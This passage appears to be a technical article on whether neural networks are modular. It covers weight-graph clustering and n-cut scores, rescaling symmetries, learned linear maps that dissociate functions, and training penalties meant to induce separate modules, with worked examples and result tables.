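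The layout of the input might also contribute to clustering. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. A hidden neuron that takes most of its input from one region will have strong edges to the pixels there, and so will its neighbours in the graph. The resulting clusters could correspond to regions of the image without doing separate sub-tasks. But this can't be the whole reason why trained networks are more clustered than their shuffled copies, because Filan and colleagues found the same result in networks that memorized images of random noise, where neighbouring pixels are unrelated.

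Studies of networks with built-in structure give the rival view more direct support. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined how the separation between sub-networks relates to their functional specialization. In a carefully constructed example, every measure of specialization rose as the connections between sub-networks became sparser. But only very strong separation guaranteed specialization, and networks with moderately high separation could have almost none. In the pruned MLPs, around 70% of a cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster, which is far from strong separation. The comparison is loose because the studies measure separation differently, but it still makes inferring function from an n-cut of 8 or 9 risky. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to have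 clusters that interact less and found no increase in task specialization, although the circuits in those networks were smaller.

### A change of scale that moves a neuron

The rescaling that made a network look more clusterable in the previous section can also move a neuron from one cluster to another. It leaves the outputs unchanged because, for any positive number $\alpha$, the ReLU function satisfies

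$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels the change. The Berkeley MLPs have 1,024 hidden neurons, and each neuron can have its own $\alpha$. Each network therefore belongs to an enormous family of networks that give identical answers but have different weight graphs.

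The six-neuron network with two clean chains, $a$–$c$–$e$ and $b$–$d$–$f$, has weights of 0.9 along the chains and 0.1 between them. Its best division follows the chains and has an n-cut of 0.2.

With $\alpha = 10$ for neuron $d$, the weights into $d$ become 9 from $b$ and 1 from $a$. The weights out of it become 0.09 to $f$ and 0.01 to $e$. The original division, $\{a,c,e\}$ against $\{b,d,f\}$, now cuts edges with a total weight of 1.21, and the volumes of the two groups are 4.81 and 19.39. Its score is

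$$\frac{1.21}{4.81} + \frac{1.21}{19.39} \approx 0.314$$

Moving $f$ to the other group reduces the cut to 1.20 and makes the volumes 5.00 and 19.20:

$$\frac{1.20}{5.00} + \frac{1.20}{19.20} = 0.3025$$

No other division scores lower, so the preferred clusters are now $\{a,c,e,f\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. Neuron $f$ has moved to $c$'s cluster because its edge to $c$ has a weight of 0.1 and its edge to $d$ only 0.09. But the output of $d$ is now ten times as large, so if $c$ and $d$ were about equally active originally, $d$ still affects $f$ nine times as strongly as $c$ does. A lesion of $d$ would change the outputs exactly as it would have before, even though the clusters are different.

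Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't remove the problem. The copies reuse the rescaled weights, so their scores change as well, and the p-value can change with them.

Filan and colleagues removed this freedom of scale when they trained networks for a low n-cut, which they did with a penalty on the low eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. Rescaling, they remark, doesn't make a network more modular "in any real sense". After every training step, they computed for each hidden neuron with incoming weights $w_i$ and bias $b$

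$$x = \sqrt{b^2 + \sum_i w_i^2}$$

They then multiplied the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt{2}/x$ and the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt{2}$. This leaves the function unchanged and gives the incoming weights and bias of every hidden neuron the same total size. They went through the layers from first to last, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. They chose $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the benefits of a standard method for setting the starting weights in ReLU networks.

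If the six-neuron network has no biases, this normalization undoes the rescaling of $d$. Neuron $f$ returns to the cluster with $b$ and $d$, and the n-cut is 0.2 again. The choice of scale is still a convention, since the normalization gives a rarely active neuron the same total input size as one that is always active.

The paper describes this step only for training with the eigenvalue penalty, not for the ten unpenalized networks used as a comparison. Those experiments used small MLPs, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. In CNNs, adjusting for batch normalization removes part of the ambiguity, because scaling up a channel's incoming weights also scales up the standard deviation that divides them. But one can still multiply the channel's learned factor and offset by $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's weights by $\alpha$.

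The published clusters aren't necessarily artefacts, because the scales that training produces aren't random, and some training methods favour particular ones. An L2 penalty, for example, is smallest at the scale where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. In the six-neuron network, both sums for $d$ are 0.82 before the rescaling. Afterwards they are 82 and 0.0082, and an L2 penalty would push the weights back. Networks trained without a penalty have no such pressure. One could normalize the trained networks, cluster them again, and see whether the same neurons stay together, but Filan and colleagues don't report doing this.

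### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If clusters are working parts | If clusters are by-products |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Trained networks score lower than shuffled copies, even when the zeros stay in place. | Copies with the same weights score about as low, or the gap comes from duplicates, input layout or scale. |
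| Causes | Clusterability grows as a network learns, and most on tasks that split into separate sub-tasks. | Clusterability follows pruning, penalties and dropout, whether or not the task splits. |
| Lesions | Removing a cluster does unusual damage, and different clusters affect different abilities. | Removing a cluster does no more damage than removing other neurons with equally strong connections. |
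| Visualizations | One image can strongly excite a whole cluster, and it shows a feature that serves a sub-task. | Neurons in a cluster respond alike only because they share inputs or duplicate each other. |

Comparing trained networks with shuffled copies can weaken the view that clusters are working parts more than it can support it. If trained networks scored no lower than their shuffled copies, there would be no special arrangement of weights to explain. A lower score rules out only the simplest version of the rival view, in which the mix of large and small weights accounts for everything. Experiments that change the task but keep the architecture and training method the same provide stronger evidence, because they test what causes clustering. If networks clustered more whenever their task had separable parts, that would be hard to explain if clusters were purely by-products.

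Lesions test function directly, but the choice of control matters. The 2020 experiment matched its random neurons to each subcluster by number and layer, but not by connection strength. A subcluster might therefore be important only because its neurons are unusually well connected, and those neurons would matter in any grouping. In a double dissociation, damage to one cluster harms ability A but not B, and damage to another does the reverse. That pattern is harder to explain by connection strength, since stronger connections alone would make one lesion worse for both abilities.

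Visualizations are the weakest way to tell the views apart, because neurons with strong connections to the same earlier neurons should be fairly easy to excite together, whatever they contribute to the answer. Visualizations also test something different from lesions. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) grouped the neurons in a hidden layer by function, using "upstream" measures of how neurons respond to inputs and "downstream" measures of how they affect outputs, and the two kinds of measure consistently gave different modules. Visualizations give upstream evidence and lesions give downstream evidence, so a cluster could pass one test and fail the other without either result being wrong.

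## The view that functions are separate, but not neuron by neuron

On both the working-parts view and the by-product view, a part of a network, if there is one, is a set of neurons. On a third view, two functions can be entirely separate even though every neuron serves both, because each function can have its own direction in the space of possible activations. If networks work this way, clustering neurons is the wrong way to look for parts, and finding no working parts among the clusters is poor evidence that a network has none.

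### How separate functions can look entangled

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of things, such as the motion of a stimulus, its colour, and which of the two the task asks about. In research on artificial networks, the related term superposition means that features share a limited number of dimensions, which lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons.

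A layer of $D$ neurons produces $D$ activations for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in a $D$-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A function may lie along an axis or, equally well, along a diagonal.

Suppose that in the six-neuron network, output $e$ has to report input $a$ and output $f$ has to report input $b$. The simplest solution has two chains, $a$–$c$–$e$ and $b$–$d$–$f$, with weights of 1 and no other connections. Its n-cut is 0. Another solution rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

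$$c=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad d=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad e=\frac{c+d}{\sqrt2}=a,\qquad f=\frac{d-c}{\sqrt2}=b$$

The answers are identical, but all eight connections now have size 0.71, and the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1. Switching off $c$ makes both outputs equal the average of $a$ and $b$. Neither the connection strengths nor the lesion gives any sign of two separate functions.

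The functions come apart again if one lesions a direction instead of a neuron. Subtracting the same amount from $c$ and $d$, so that they add up to zero, silences $e$ and leaves $f$ exactly right, because $f$ depends only on the difference between them. (Here $c$ is sometimes negative, which a ReLU neuron doesn't allow, but suitable biases get round this if the inputs stay within a known range.)

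Superposition is a harder case. If three functions share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart, no rotation can give each function its own axis, because there are only two axes. Erasing one function's direction also weakens each of the others by a quarter. This overlap may do little harm if the functions are seldom needed at the same time, but it is real, unlike the apparent overlap between the two functions in the rotated network.

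### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test. They take a layer's activations $h$, multiply them by a matrix $Q$, and split the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block $z_A$ should serve function A and block $z_B$ function B, while $z_{\text{res}}$ holds whatever is left. How separate the functions are depends on what $Q$ has to do to pull them apart:

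- At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles. Formally, $Q^\top Q = I$.
- At the linear level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, subject to a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

Each level includes the one before it. The rotated six-neuron network fails at the unit level but passes at the orthogonal level. A linear map is needed when the directions of two functions meet at an angle other than 90 degrees. This standard is easy to meet, because some linear map will make any two distinct directions perpendicular, and only the limit on stretching rules out any pair.

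For networks that perform explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues learn $Q$ from the correct answers. They attach one simple readout, $f_A$, that predicts the answers to task A from $z_A$ alone, and another, $f_B$, that predicts the answers to task B from $z_B$ alone. They then adjust $Q$ and the readouts together to minimize

$$E_A + E_B + \lambda R(Q)$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ measure how far each readout's predictions are from the correct answers, and $R(Q)$ is a penalty that keeps $Q$ within the permitted level. Nothing in this sum rewards keeping information about task A out of $z_B$. But every 100 rounds of training they also estimate how selectively each block affects its own task, and they keep the version that does best, so the procedure does lean towards a dissociation.

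The test itself is a lesion. While the network works through new trials, they apply $Q$ at every time step, set one block to zero, transform back, and let the network carry on. A double dissociation index summarizes the damage:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is removed, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is removed. The index is positive only if the smaller of the two tasks' $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ values exceeds the larger of their $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ values.

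One experiment used ten networks that received evidence about motion and colour together and had to report whichever one a cue asked for. The intact networks were right about 87% of the time on both. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour, while removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller intended loss is 31 points and the larger accidental loss is 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so the index could hardly have gone above 0.37. These results needed a more general linear map than reordering neurons or rotating the space, both of which gave scores near zero for blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions out of 256.

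### Networks trained on eleven tasks

The main experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each time step. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 short cognitive tasks from an earlier neuroscience study. They focused on two tasks with little in common: Anti, in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1, in which it must indicate which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used an activation function called softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which limits activity to between −1 and 1.

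To choose neurons for each task, they measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each one:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B}$$

A neuron that varies only during task A scores 1, and one that varies only during task B scores −1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons were beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other. In the tanh networks only 30% were, and the earlier study had concluded from a similar pattern that tanh networks lack modular structure. The double dissociation index tells a different story:

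| How $Q$ separates Anti from DM1 | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of neurons | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the target, so random guessing would be right one time in five. The intact networks scored above 95%, so the softplus results are nearly as strong as they could be if lesions reduce a network to guessing. In the tanh networks, lesioning neurons did too much unintended damage to show any selective effect, but lesioning directions produced a clear dissociation.

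Part of the rise in score from level to level comes from the method. The search for a rotation starts from the ranked neurons, and the search for a linear map starts from the best rotation, so each level should seldom score lower than the one before. That can't explain why tanh networks go from 0.00 to 0.37, though, because starting from a solution that scores zero gives little advantage.

The softplus column matters at least as much as the tanh column for weight clustering, because the Berkeley networks use ReLU, which softplus closely resembles. In the softplus networks, plain sets of neurons were enough to give a double dissociation, so the objection that neurons are the wrong unit may apply less to the networks in the clustering papers than to others. But Saha and colleagues picked those neurons based on their activity during two chosen tasks, and an algorithm that uses only weights might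 not pick the same ones.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues learned $Q$ for pretrained image models from examples that share one property and differ in another, because these models don't have two separate tasks to score. They rendered each of 800 photographs in 800 painting styles. They then trained $Q$ so that versions of the same scene lay close together in a content block, and different scenes in the same style did so in a style block.

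They tested the result on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style, then did the same for content. The selectivity ratio is the count from the block meant for that property divided by the count from the other block, so it is 1 if the two blocks do equally well. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, reordering neurons gave ratios of 1.1 for style and 1.0 for content. Rotation raised them to 7.2 and 2.6, and a linear map to 16.1 and 5.3.

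VGG networks and ResNets, two of the families that Filan and colleagues clustered, gave different results. In the VGG networks, sets of neurons reached ratios between 1.4 and 2.1 for style but stayed around 1 for content, and linear maps again did far better on both. In the ResNets, no kind of map separated the two properties well. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily isolate.

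In language models, they separated syntax from meaning. A sentence's partner in meaning was a paraphrase, and its partners in syntax were sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. The score is 0 if both blocks retrieve the right kind of partner equally well, and 1 if only the intended block retrieves it at all. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, sets of neurons scored 0 for both properties when only the closest match counted. A linear map scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning. In the smaller Pythia 410M, sets of neurons scored 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning, still far below the linear map's 0.94 and 0.66.

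All the image and language results rest on retrieval. Saha and colleagues didn't remove the content block and check whether the model got worse at recognizing objects while still judging textures well, though they name this kind of test as the natural next step. The test matters because a network can hold information along a direction it doesn't rely on. In their motion and colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion evidence, but erasing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval results show that content and style occupy different directions, but not whether the model uses them separately.

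### Does the map find modules or make them?

A flexible enough map might be able to produce a dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. For each learned map, 100 random maps stretched space by the same amounts but in different directions, and these had an average index of 0.0009. New maps learned after shuffling the correct answers had an index of 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base brought its selectivity ratios down to about 1.

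They also tested functions that should not separate, pairing DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli and with a version that adds a second set of stimuli for the network to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, no pair scored above 0.06 in softplus networks or 0.01 in tanh networks. This is the most persuasive control because each of the 11 tasks has its own identifying signal in the input, and if that signal alone could produce a dissociation, these pairs would have separated too.

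The controls show that linear maps can't dissociate just anything, but they don't show that training created the separation. Shuffled labels have no relation to the activations, so a map would find nothing in any network, trained or not. An image's style may also already differ from its content in ways that survive a pass through random weights. Running the same procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture would test this. If it gave similar ratios, the separation would come from the images, not from training. Saha and colleagues report no such comparison.

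An untrained recurrent network can't perform the tasks, so it can't serve as a control for the lesion experiments. A different check could be to remove the Anti block and measure performance on all ten remaining tasks. If the block contains machinery specific to Anti, performance on the tasks unrelated to Anti should hold up as well as it does on DM1. The published test measures only the two tasks that the map was built to separate, and whether the approach extends to more than two functions is still an open question.

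Learning a map also requires someone to name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each, whereas clustering the weight graph requires neither. Researchers can use a learned map to confirm a guess that content and style are separate, but they need the guess first, and a network may perform functions that nobody has named yet.

### Grouping neurons by what drives them or by what they affect

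Even if neurons are the right unit, one can group them by what drives them (upstream similarity) or by what they affect (downstream similarity). *Clustering units in neural networks* compared four measures of similarity, each with and without a correction for how strongly individual neurons vary.

Two of the four measures are upstream. One asks whether two neurons' activations rise and fall together across images, and the other whether the same changes to the input affect both. The remaining two are downstream. One asks whether two neurons push the network's outputs in similar ways. The other uses the loss $L$:

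$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The sum runs over $K$ images, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the neurons' activations. The result is large when the effect of one neuron on the loss depends heavily on the other. For every measure, the researchers divided each hidden layer into groups that maximized the modularity score $Q$, then checked how well one grouping predicted another.

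They trained more than 300 MLPs on MNIST, including wider and deeper ones. The upstream groupings generally agreed with one another, and so did the downstream groupings, but the upstream groupings agreed little with the downstream ones. Two different groupings can be almost equally good, so they also scored the groups from each measure using the similarities from another, and found the same pattern.

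Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it reflects the architecture or the measures themselves. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, which also brought upstream and downstream groupings slightly closer together. An earlier version of *Clustering units in neural networks* reports moderate agreement between some upstream and downstream groupings under a strong L1 penalty. Pruned networks might behave similarly, since pruning also removes weak connections.

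All of these networks classified handwritten digits, a task that may have no natural sub-tasks. The researchers thought it plausible that the two kinds of grouping would align better on more structured problems. Even so, the finding makes Saha and colleagues' retrieval results harder to interpret. Those results are upstream evidence, based on how activations vary with content and style. Their lesions of recurrent networks are downstream evidence, but an image model might not pass the same test. Spectral clustering of the weight graph differs from both because it uses a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections together.

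### Clustering pieces of the weights

Instead of rotating the activations, one can break up the weights. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, in the incoming activations and writes one direction, $u_c$, in the outgoing activations. Neither direction has to align with a single neuron. Training adjusts the pieces so that, for any given input, removing all but a few of them barely changes the output.

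A working part of a network would probably need pieces from several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) left implicit how to group them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, supplied an explicit method and used it on a language model with 67 million parameters. It groups pieces that matter at the same moments, by looking for the grouping with the lowest cost

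$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ matters, $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large groups. Merging two pieces makes the list of groups shorter, but whenever only one of them matters, the description has to include the other as well. A merger therefore pays off only if the pieces usually matter together. The strength of the connections between pieces plays no role, so these clusters are based on shared use and have no counterpart to the n-cut.

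The evidence about the clusters is thin. Bushnaq and colleagues found most single pieces understandable without grouping, used clusters only rarely, and didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. They decomposed the same model more than once, from different random starts. On a scale where identical pieces score 1, the average similarity between a cluster and its best match in another run was 0.32, against 0.28 for single pieces. Clustering barely made the results more repeatable, and a typical cluster had no close counterpart in another run. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, so they are unsure how much weight to give these numbers.

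Other recent work suggests that individual neurons may still be a useful unit of analysis. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) scores how much each neuron contributes to a language model's output on each prompt, links neurons that repeatedly contribute together, and applies the Leiden community detection algorithm to the resulting graph. It finds behaviours that depend on small groups of neurons. The method leaves many prompts unexplained, either because the model spreads the computation for them over many neurons or because the search misses the right groups.

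## The view that separate parts have to be trained in

The rotated six-neuron network does two unrelated jobs and spreads both across the same two hidden neurons. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because rotating the hidden layer by any angle leaves the answers unchanged, and only a few angles give each output its own neuron. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, describe more generally how early layers can mix their inputs arbitrarily and later layers can undo the mixing. Far more solutions mix channels than keep them separate, so training that rewards only correct answers will tend to find a mixture. On this view, anyone who wants each job to have its own neurons has to change the training.

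Building a network out of modules may not be enough to make them specialize either. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments on systems of parallel modules. Systems whose modules specialized well also performed well, but ordinary training alone did not produce good specialization.

### Lowering the eigenvalues

In 2021, Filan and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging clusters. The first adds a penalty to the loss based on the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which the Cheeger inequality relates to how well the graph divides. They used the eigenvalues instead of the n-cut itself because the n-cut depends on a division produced by k-means, which can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. The eigenvalues change more smoothly.

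Let $h$ be the smallest share of edge weight, $W(X,\bar{X})/\mathrm{vol}(X)$, that leaves any group $X$ with at most half the total volume. The inequality is

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue. The right-hand side is the useful one for training, because pushing $\lambda_2$ towards 0 forces a clean division to exist. The guarantee is loose. In the six-neuron network with two clean chains, $\lambda_2$ is 0.2 and $h$ is 0.1, but the inequality only guarantees that $h$ is at most 0.63. The best n-cut for two groups always lies between $h$ and $2h$.

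A 2014 theorem by Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan extends this to more groups. Suppose one picks $k$ non-overlapping groups so that the worst of them loses as small a share of its edge weight as possible, and calls that share $\rho(k)$. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{2} \le \rho(k) \le C k^2 \sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

for some constant $C$. A low fourth eigenvalue therefore means that the graph contains four fairly well-separated groups.

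Training also requires the gradient, meaning how much the eigenvalue changes when each weight changes. If $S$ is a symmetric matrix and $u$ is an eigenvector of length 1, then $\lambda = u^\top S u$. Changing $S$ slightly also changes $u$, but because $u$ keeps its length, this has no first-order effect on $\lambda$. What remains is $d\lambda = u^\top (dS)\, u$, or

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial S} = u u^\top$$

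The derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to a symmetric matrix is the outer product of the unit eigenvector $u$ with itself, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i u_j$. The formula holds when no other eigenvalue has the same value. The normalized Laplacian isn't symmetric, so Filan and colleagues use $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues, and then apply the chain rule to get the derivative with respect to the network's weights.

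The result is easier to interpret for a single edge. Let $x$ be the solution of $Lx = \lambda Dx$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i x_i^2 = 1$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (x_i - x_j)^2 - \lambda\,(x_i^2 + x_j^2)$$

In the two-chain network, the derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to an edge's weight is 0.45 for each weak edge between the chains and −0.05 for each strong edge inside a chain. Gradient descent on the eigenvalue would therefore shrink the edges between the chains and slightly strengthen the edges within them.

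Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, each with a weight of 0.1, while fixing the scale of every hidden neuron. They trained ten small MLPs with the penalty and ten without, and measured all of them before and after pruning. The table shows averages over each group of ten networks, except for the column that counts networks.

| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
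|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| Penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut but lowered that of their shuffled copies even more. The penalized networks were typically less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights, which suggests that the penalty worked largely by making the weights more uneven. One possible reason is that the penalty concerns divisions into up to four groups, while Filan and colleagues computed the n-cut for 12.

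With pruning, the penalty also improved the arrangement of the weights, increasing the average gap between the networks and their shuffled copies from 0.32 to 0.80. The error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a large increase on images of digits, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. They tested the penalty only on small networks because computing eigenvalues was slow, and discovered just before publication that a coding problem had caused most of the slowness.

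### Starting from clusters

The second method changes only the starting weights. After the usual random initialization, each hidden neuron receives one of $c$ tags at random. Every weight between neurons with different tags is then multiplied by a number $\beta$ below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

$$1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$$

About one in $c$ pairs of neurons has matching tags, so this keeps the average size of the weights the same. Training then proceeds as usual. For MLPs, Filan and colleagues used ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, which multiplies same-tag weights by 4.6. At the start of training, about 46% of the weight between hidden layers connects neurons with the same tag, compared with 10% under ordinary initialization.

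This worked much better than the penalty. Pruned MLPs trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 after ordinary initialization and 9.20 for their own shuffled copies. The results for Fashion-MNIST were similar. On both datasets, with and without pruning, all five networks scored lower than all 50 of their shuffles, and test accuracy did not fall.

In convolutional networks, the method had little effect. The small unpruned CNNs all scored lower than their shuffles, but only by about 0.1, and none of the pruned CNNs scored lower than theirs. None of the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored lower than all of its shuffles. The comparison between architectures isn't quite fair, though, because Filan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.8$ for the convolutional networks, which multiplies same-tag weights by only 2.8.

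The success in MLPs may be weak evidence of how networks organize their work. The tags are random, so the clusters exist before the network is trained. Training may have left much of this pattern in place. Pruning then removes the smallest weights, many of which started small because they joined neurons with different tags. Filan and colleagues measured n-cut and accuracy for both methods, but did not test what the resulting clusters do.

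### Fixed blocks with little traffic between them

Later methods kept the penalty but based it on something simpler than eigenvalues. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took inspiration from the brain, where neurons have positions and long connections use more resources. In an ordinary network, the neurons of a layer can trade places without affecting the loss or the usual penalties. Liu and colleagues suspected that this freedom is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. They gave each neuron a position and penalized long connections, which produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks.

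Golechha and colleagues penalize connections between groups directly. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and measure

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

$C$ is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters, and about $1/k$ for a random division. It covers one layer of weights at a time, whereas the n-cut covers the whole network. $C$ also squares the weights, so small ones count for very little. In either layer of the two-chain network, 90% of the absolute weight stays inside the chains, but $C$ is 0.988.

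Golechha and colleagues measured $C$ in ordinary networks before training others for high $C$, using a version of spectral clustering adapted to single layers. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters had a $C$ of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters. They concluded that the clusters in ordinary networks are highly "enmeshed". This fits the Berkeley results, since a network can score lower than all its shuffled versions even when most of its edge weight runs between clusters.

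One step of the published algorithm makes these scores hard to interpret. It runs k-means separately on a layer's input and output neurons, numbers the clusters in each set arbitrarily, and has no rule for matching the two sets. A bad match would put $C$ near chance even in a layer that divides well. Pythia's scores for four, six and eight clusters are slightly below chance, which is odd for an algorithm designed to find good divisions.

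The training loss is the ordinary loss minus $\lambda C$ for each layer that should become modular, so a higher $C$ lowers the loss. Golechha and colleagues cut each layer into four equal blocks of adjacent neurons rather than looking for natural clusters first, because starting from clusters that the algorithm had found made no lasting difference. Training then removed nearly all the weight between the blocks. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised Pythia's $C$ for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer with every part fully clustered still learned to add numbers and report the remainder after division by 113.

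To find out what the clusters do, the researchers switched off one cluster at a time, and also switched off all but one. A cluster is sufficient for trucks if the network can recognize them using only that cluster, and necessary if the network fails on trucks without it. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for trucks. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialized in particular classes, so the truck cluster is no evidence that the penalty helped. With only four clusters and ten classes, almost any cluster will matter more to some classes than to others.

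Tests on language models didn't find specialization either. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialize in different categories of question with or without the penalty, and the penalized model performed worse. The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart. According to the main text, most answers in the modular model depended on one or two of the four clusters, but according to the appendix, three of the four were each enough on their own for many examples.

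The one clear difference was in circuit size. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network didn't need and counted the parameters that remained. These circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The smaller circuits probably reflect a change in how the network computes its answers, and not just the weights deleted by the penalty, because the researchers calculated that connections between clusters make up only 0.4% of the network. Their count of 1,024 such connections looks too low, since a 64-by-64 layer in four equal blocks has 3,072 connections between blocks, but that is still only about 1% of the network. A smaller circuit should be easier to study, though nobody has shown that people understand these ones better.

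The claims for this method have shrunk over time. Golechha, Cope and Schoots introduced it in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), which Golechha withdrew in July 2025. A partly different team released an extended version in February 2025 as *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, then revised it in July 2025 under a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. The revised abstract reports that the trained clusters don't show more task specialization, but it keeps the finding about smaller circuits. The conclusion adds that the modules didn't bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

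### Making mixed signals costly

A penalty on weights alone can separate groups of neurons without giving them different jobs. Qian and colleagues propose a penalty that also depends on activity, so it reflects how the network uses its connections.

Their test task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different random function of just one input. An MLP with three hidden layers of 32 neurons has to learn all four functions at once. During training, they add random noise to each neuron's activation $h$, with variance

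$$\sigma^2 |h|^\alpha$$

The noise is the same for every neuron when $\alpha$ is 0, but increases with a neuron's activity when $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, as in the brain. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the network developed four separate channels when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0.

They detected the channels with a method related to the Berkeley one. For each layer, they compared the absolute values of the neurons' incoming weights and built a graph that joins neurons with similar values. Four eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian near 0, followed by a jump, indicate four groups.

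The mathematics explains why the type of noise matters. In a network with one hidden layer, noise in the hidden neurons adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2\, |h_i|^\alpha$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $j$. For $\alpha = 0$, the activations drop out and this is an ordinary L2 penalty, which stays the same when one rotates the hidden layer. Mixing therefore costs nothing. For $\alpha = 2$, the error depends on each weight multiplied by the activation it carries.

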